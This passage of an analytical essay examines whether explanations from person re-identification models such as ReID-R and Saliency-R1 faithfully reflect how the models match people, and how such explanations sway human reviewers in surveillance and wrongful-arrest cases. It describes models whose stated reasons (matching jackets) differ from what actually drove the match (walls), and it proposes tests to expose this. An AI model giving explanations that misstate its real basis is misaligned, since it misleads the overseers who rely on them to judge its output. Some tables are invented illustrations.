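*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by basing a reward on the model's internal workings. It estimates how much each image patch contributes to the answer through the written reasoning. Roughly, if a patch contributes 0.5 to a word in the reasoning and that word contributes 0.4 to the answer, the patch gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The reward is the share of these contributions that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant part of the image.

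ReID-R's reward always gives equal scores to two models that write the same text and give the same verdict, whereas Gong and colleagues' reward would give the model that relies on the wall a lower score if the box surrounds the person. Gong and colleagues report better reasoning and overall performance, but acknowledge that their maps, which count only direct contributions, may not be the most faithful available. The box also records what people think the model should use.

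Liu and colleagues' remedy is to reward a model only when its zoomed-in crops are enough for another model to answer the question. A similar test of ReID-R's descriptions would give a second model the two descriptions, without the images or the verdict, and ask whether they fit the same person. If the second model often can't tell in cases where ReID-R is right, ReID-R must be using information that isn't in its descriptions.

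### A test for ReID-R

In ReID-R, the images can affect the verdict through the written description or directly, because the model still has access to them when it answers. To separate the two routes, a tester can fix the text and change the image, then fix the image and change the text. The probability of "yes" is more informative than the answer itself, because it can fall without the answer changing. These numbers are invented:

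| Images | Probability of "yes" after "both jackets are red" | Probability of "yes" after "one jacket is red and one is blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| One jacket recoloured blue | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| One wall replaced | 0.94 | 0.34 |

The verdict here depends mainly on the description. Changing it lowers the probability by about 0.60, while changing the images has little effect. If the two columns had been nearly equal and replacing the wall had lowered both to 0.40, the verdict would have depended on the wall and not on the description.

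The tester then has to let the model write its own text for each edited pair, because the wall could also affect the verdict indirectly, by changing the description that the verdict depends on. For example, the model might write "both jackets are red" with the original walls, but "the jackets are different shades of red" when one wall is replaced.

Even a reassuring result would apply only to the five candidates that the language model received. The vision transformer that selected those five outputs no reasons, so the tester would have to edit the images and run it again to find out why it selected them.

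## What do explanations do to the people who check matches?

ReID-R outputs its own "yes" or "no", but in surveillance work a person usually makes the final decision. As RichardWebster and colleagues describe it, the software proposes matches and a user accepts or rejects them.

Nobody seems to have measured how attribute explanations affect people who check re-ID matches. The closest evidence is a small user study of SANE and a larger body of research on face matching. In the face-matching studies, people see an algorithm's decision, or only the faces it confused, without an explanation.

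### A check that nearly always succeeds

An operator who reads "both wear a red jacket" will probably check the jackets. How useful that check is depends on whether the operator or the software chose to compare jackets. Suppose there are ten attributes, and a random stranger has a 20% chance of sharing each one with the person in the query, independently of the others. If the operator decides in advance to compare jackets, 80% of strangers fail the check. If the software instead looks at the pair first and names an attribute they share, it can find one for 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of strangers, and an operator who checks only that attribute will reject none of those strangers.

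The share will be even higher among the top candidates, because the model has already picked out people who resemble the query. If it ranks by colour and a hundred people in the gallery wear red jackets, the first ten candidates will probably all be wearing one, so the jacket can't separate the right person from the other nine.

An unfaithful explanation can also lead the operator to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model matched the office pair by the corridor, but the explanation cites the red jackets. The operator may then notice the similar walls and take them as extra support, even though the model already used them to make the match. A faithful explanation would have prevented this. It would also have shown the operator that the jackets were fresh evidence, since a model that matches corridors doesn't select people for wearing red.

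### How well people catch false matches

According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person working without an algorithm gets 10% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, depending on the test.

Pairs that an algorithm gets wrong are harder than average. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of different people whom four commercial face recognition algorithms had scored as very similar. They showed 801 untrained reviewers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The reviewers saw no scores or verdicts.

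Reviewers accepted 8.5% of falsely matched pairs as the same person when the pairs came from the loosest security setting, at which an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They accepted 21% at the strictest setting, at which it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Each false match that reaches a reviewer at the strictest setting is therefore more than twice as likely to fool them, but that setting still leaves fewer errors overall. At these rates, a million comparisons of strangers would give about 900 false matches in the loosest band and 9 in the strictest, and reviewers would accept roughly 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9.

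The reviewers also recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, so part of their success came from a tendency to answer "different". Edakoth and colleagues suggest that showing three times as many pairs of different people as pairs of the same person may have encouraged this. They also found that false acceptances varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, perhaps because some algorithms rely on similar features to people. If so, the same problem applies to re-ID. A model that matches people by their clothes will confuse strangers in similar clothes, and an operator who also relies on clothes will have trouble noticing the mistake.

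Long lists of candidates make matches harder to check. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), professional face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 or 100 images. With longer lists, they picked the wrong person more often and found the right one less often. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after an examiner chose the ninth image from a list of 243.

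How often the software is wrong also affects how well people catch its errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a study in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth were. An operator who works through a ranked gallery sees mostly mismatches, while one who sees only the matches above a strict threshold may see very few and is more likely to accept them.

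### What a verdict does to the reviewer

Operators normally see the algorithm's decision, and seeing a decision influences people's own judgement. In Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, 376 volunteers rated the similarity of faces after seeing someone else's decision about them. The decision shifted their ratings, and it made no difference whether they believed it came from a computer or a person.

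Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how this affects accuracy. Each of the 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces, each for two to ten seconds. For each pair, they gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and then gave a final answer. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, and the participants knew its accuracy.

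| | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 65.3 |
| People after seeing the system's verdict | 78.9 |
| System alone | 92.3 |

The system's verdict helped people on average, but they still did worse than the system alone. On the six pairs where the system was wrong, which are the cases human reviewers are there for, people's accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% of its starting value, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

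People who were unsure gave way most easily. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs where they had been guessing, but on only 6.7% of those where they had felt certain. When it was right, the figures were almost the same, at 30% and 6.7%. (These percentages include pairs on which the person and the system already agreed, so they understate how often people gave way in a disagreement.)

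Participants saw the verdict only after the faces had disappeared, so they couldn't look again, as an operator could. They were also members of the public. But Hua and colleagues point out that several earlier studies found the same pattern, and that professional experience doesn't reliably improve face matching.

The word "same" alone was enough to produce this effect. An attribute explanation also gives an unsure person a detail to look for and find. This would probably make them defer to the system more often, but the experiments on faces didn't test it.

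### Guessing what the model prefers

Plummer and colleagues tested explanations on people with a guessing game. Participants saw an image A and two others, B and C, and had to guess which one the similarity model had rated as the better match for A. Seven separate groups played different versions, which showed heat maps, attributes, both or no explanation. In the attribute versions, a sentence under each pair gave a reason, such as that C matches A because C is round.

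| Shown to participants | Fashion, correct (%) | Fashion, found it helpful (%) | Animals, correct (%) | Animals, found it helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.0 | – | 42.0 | – |
| Random heat maps | 66.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Real heat maps | 56.7 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 87.5 |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5 | 66.7 | 53.1 | 69.2 |
| SANE's attribute | 68.9 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 87.5 |
| Random heat maps and SANE's attribute | 65.8 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
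| Real heat maps and SANE's attribute | 70.0 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 |

On fashion images, everyone who saw the real heat maps called them helpful, yet they guessed less accurately than people who saw no explanation. The most accurate group was the least impressed by its explanations, apart from the group shown random maps. If these figures are right, users' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them.

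But the figures are based on very few answers. The study's 59 participants answered ten questions each, and those 590 answers were spread over 14 accuracy figures, with about 42 answers per figure and eight people per group. With 42 answers, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, and more if one person's answers tend to be similarly accurate. The rise from 66.0% to 68.9% with SANE's attributes and the fall to 56.7% with heat maps could both easily be chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2.9 points would require about 4,000 answers from each group.

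The result for animals is somewhat stronger, because SANE's attributes raised accuracy from 42.0% to 61.3%. Even this gap is close to what chance could produce with so few answers, and adding real heat maps lowered accuracy to 52.5%.

Plummer and colleagues conclude that their explanations improve people's understanding of the model. The game at least tests the right thing, since participants have to judge what the model did, not say what they like. But they could win without learning the model's reasons. If the software tends to produce more natural-sounding attributes for pairs with high scores, participants only need to pick the better-sounding sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg's made-up highlights would help players in the same way.

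Players also got a point for agreeing with the model, whether or not its match was sensible, whereas an operator has to notice when the model is wrong.

### Judging the people and judging the model

An explanation can help someone decide whether two images show the same person without describing how the model compared them. RichardWebster and colleagues' heat maps of look-alikes are meant to work this way. A map only needs to show one usable difference, such as the shoes, even if the re-ID model ignored it.

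An explanation can also show an operator that a match deserves little weight, even if it contains no information about whether the two people are the same. One example is "The model matched these images mainly by the wall."

Problems start when software presents advice about what to compare in the pictures as an explanation of how the model matched them. An operator can safely follow the advice "Compare the shoes" however the model made the match. If the software instead displays "The system matched them by their shoes", the operator may rely on that claim to decide how far to trust the score.

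Each kind of claim needs its own experiment. To test claims about the model, one could show people a match with its explanation and ask how the ranking would change if one jacket were blue. The tester then edits the image, runs the model and checks the answers against the new ranking. People who have read a faithful explanation should predict the result better than people who have read none.

To test whether explanations help people judge identity, RichardWebster and colleagues propose having people judge look-alike pairs with and without the heat maps. The test should report results for true and false matches separately, because Hua and colleagues found that average accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching errors. It also needs a placebo, such as a true sentence about a randomly chosen attribute that the two people share. The numbers below are from an invented example in which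 the software proposes 80 true and 20 false matches.

| Shown with the match | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60 | 6 | 74 |
| Verdict and explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Verdict and random shared attribute | 69 | 10 | 79 |

The explanation raises accuracy by six points, but people also accept four more false matches. Naming a random attribute has nearly the same effect, so the explanations here work by making people more willing to say "yes".

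### Facial features, body type and hair

The best-documented police errors involve face recognition rather than re-ID, but some of them depended on a check of visible attributes. In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that a neighbouring police department ran the Clearview AI software, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee. A Fargo detective then compared the footage with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people police keep using it anyway*, the detective concluded from her facial features, body type and hair that she was the culprit.

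Bank records put Lipps more than 1,200 miles away at the time. She spent more than five months in jail, and the police have admitted "a few errors" (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, CNN). She has sued the city and the detective (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

The detective checked the match before accepting it. But confirming that the faces looked alike added almost no evidence, because the software had searched a very large collection of pictures for a face like the suspect's and was almost certain to find one. Body type and hair were better evidence, but large numbers of women would have fitted those too. The bank records were useful because they had nothing to do with her appearance.

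Checking attributes can also expose a mistake, if someone acts on it. New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a false face match and held him for two days. Williams said the man they wanted was eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than him (Cranmore, 2025, *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*). A face match depends little on height, so the height difference was independent evidence that the match was wrong.

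Some police departments also search video by attributes directly. Track, a tool from the US company Veritone, finds people in footage by features such as build, hair, clothing and accessories instead of the face. If an officer searches for a red jacket, every good result will show one, so the jacket can't also be a reason to think that a result shows the right person.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

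In November 2026 a US federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit go ahead against a detective accused of relying only on a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The man had shown that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque. If other courts follow, they will have to decide what counts as corroboration. Someone reading a case file could easily mistake an attribute explanation for corroboration, because it gives a reason in words that an officer can confirm from the pictures. But the explanation comes from the same images as the match, so it is not a second source of evidence.

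The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police and border authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

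The two-person rule helps most if the reviewers look at different evidence. If both reviewers read the explanation "both wear a red jacket" and look at the jackets, the second reviewer only repeats the first one's check.

It is less clear whether the Act's biometric rules cover every re-ID system. The Act defines biometric data by a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which would include build and gait but presumably not clothing. A company whose explanations list only clothes could argue that its product isn't biometric. That depends on what the model uses to match people, which can't be established from a list of garments produced after training.
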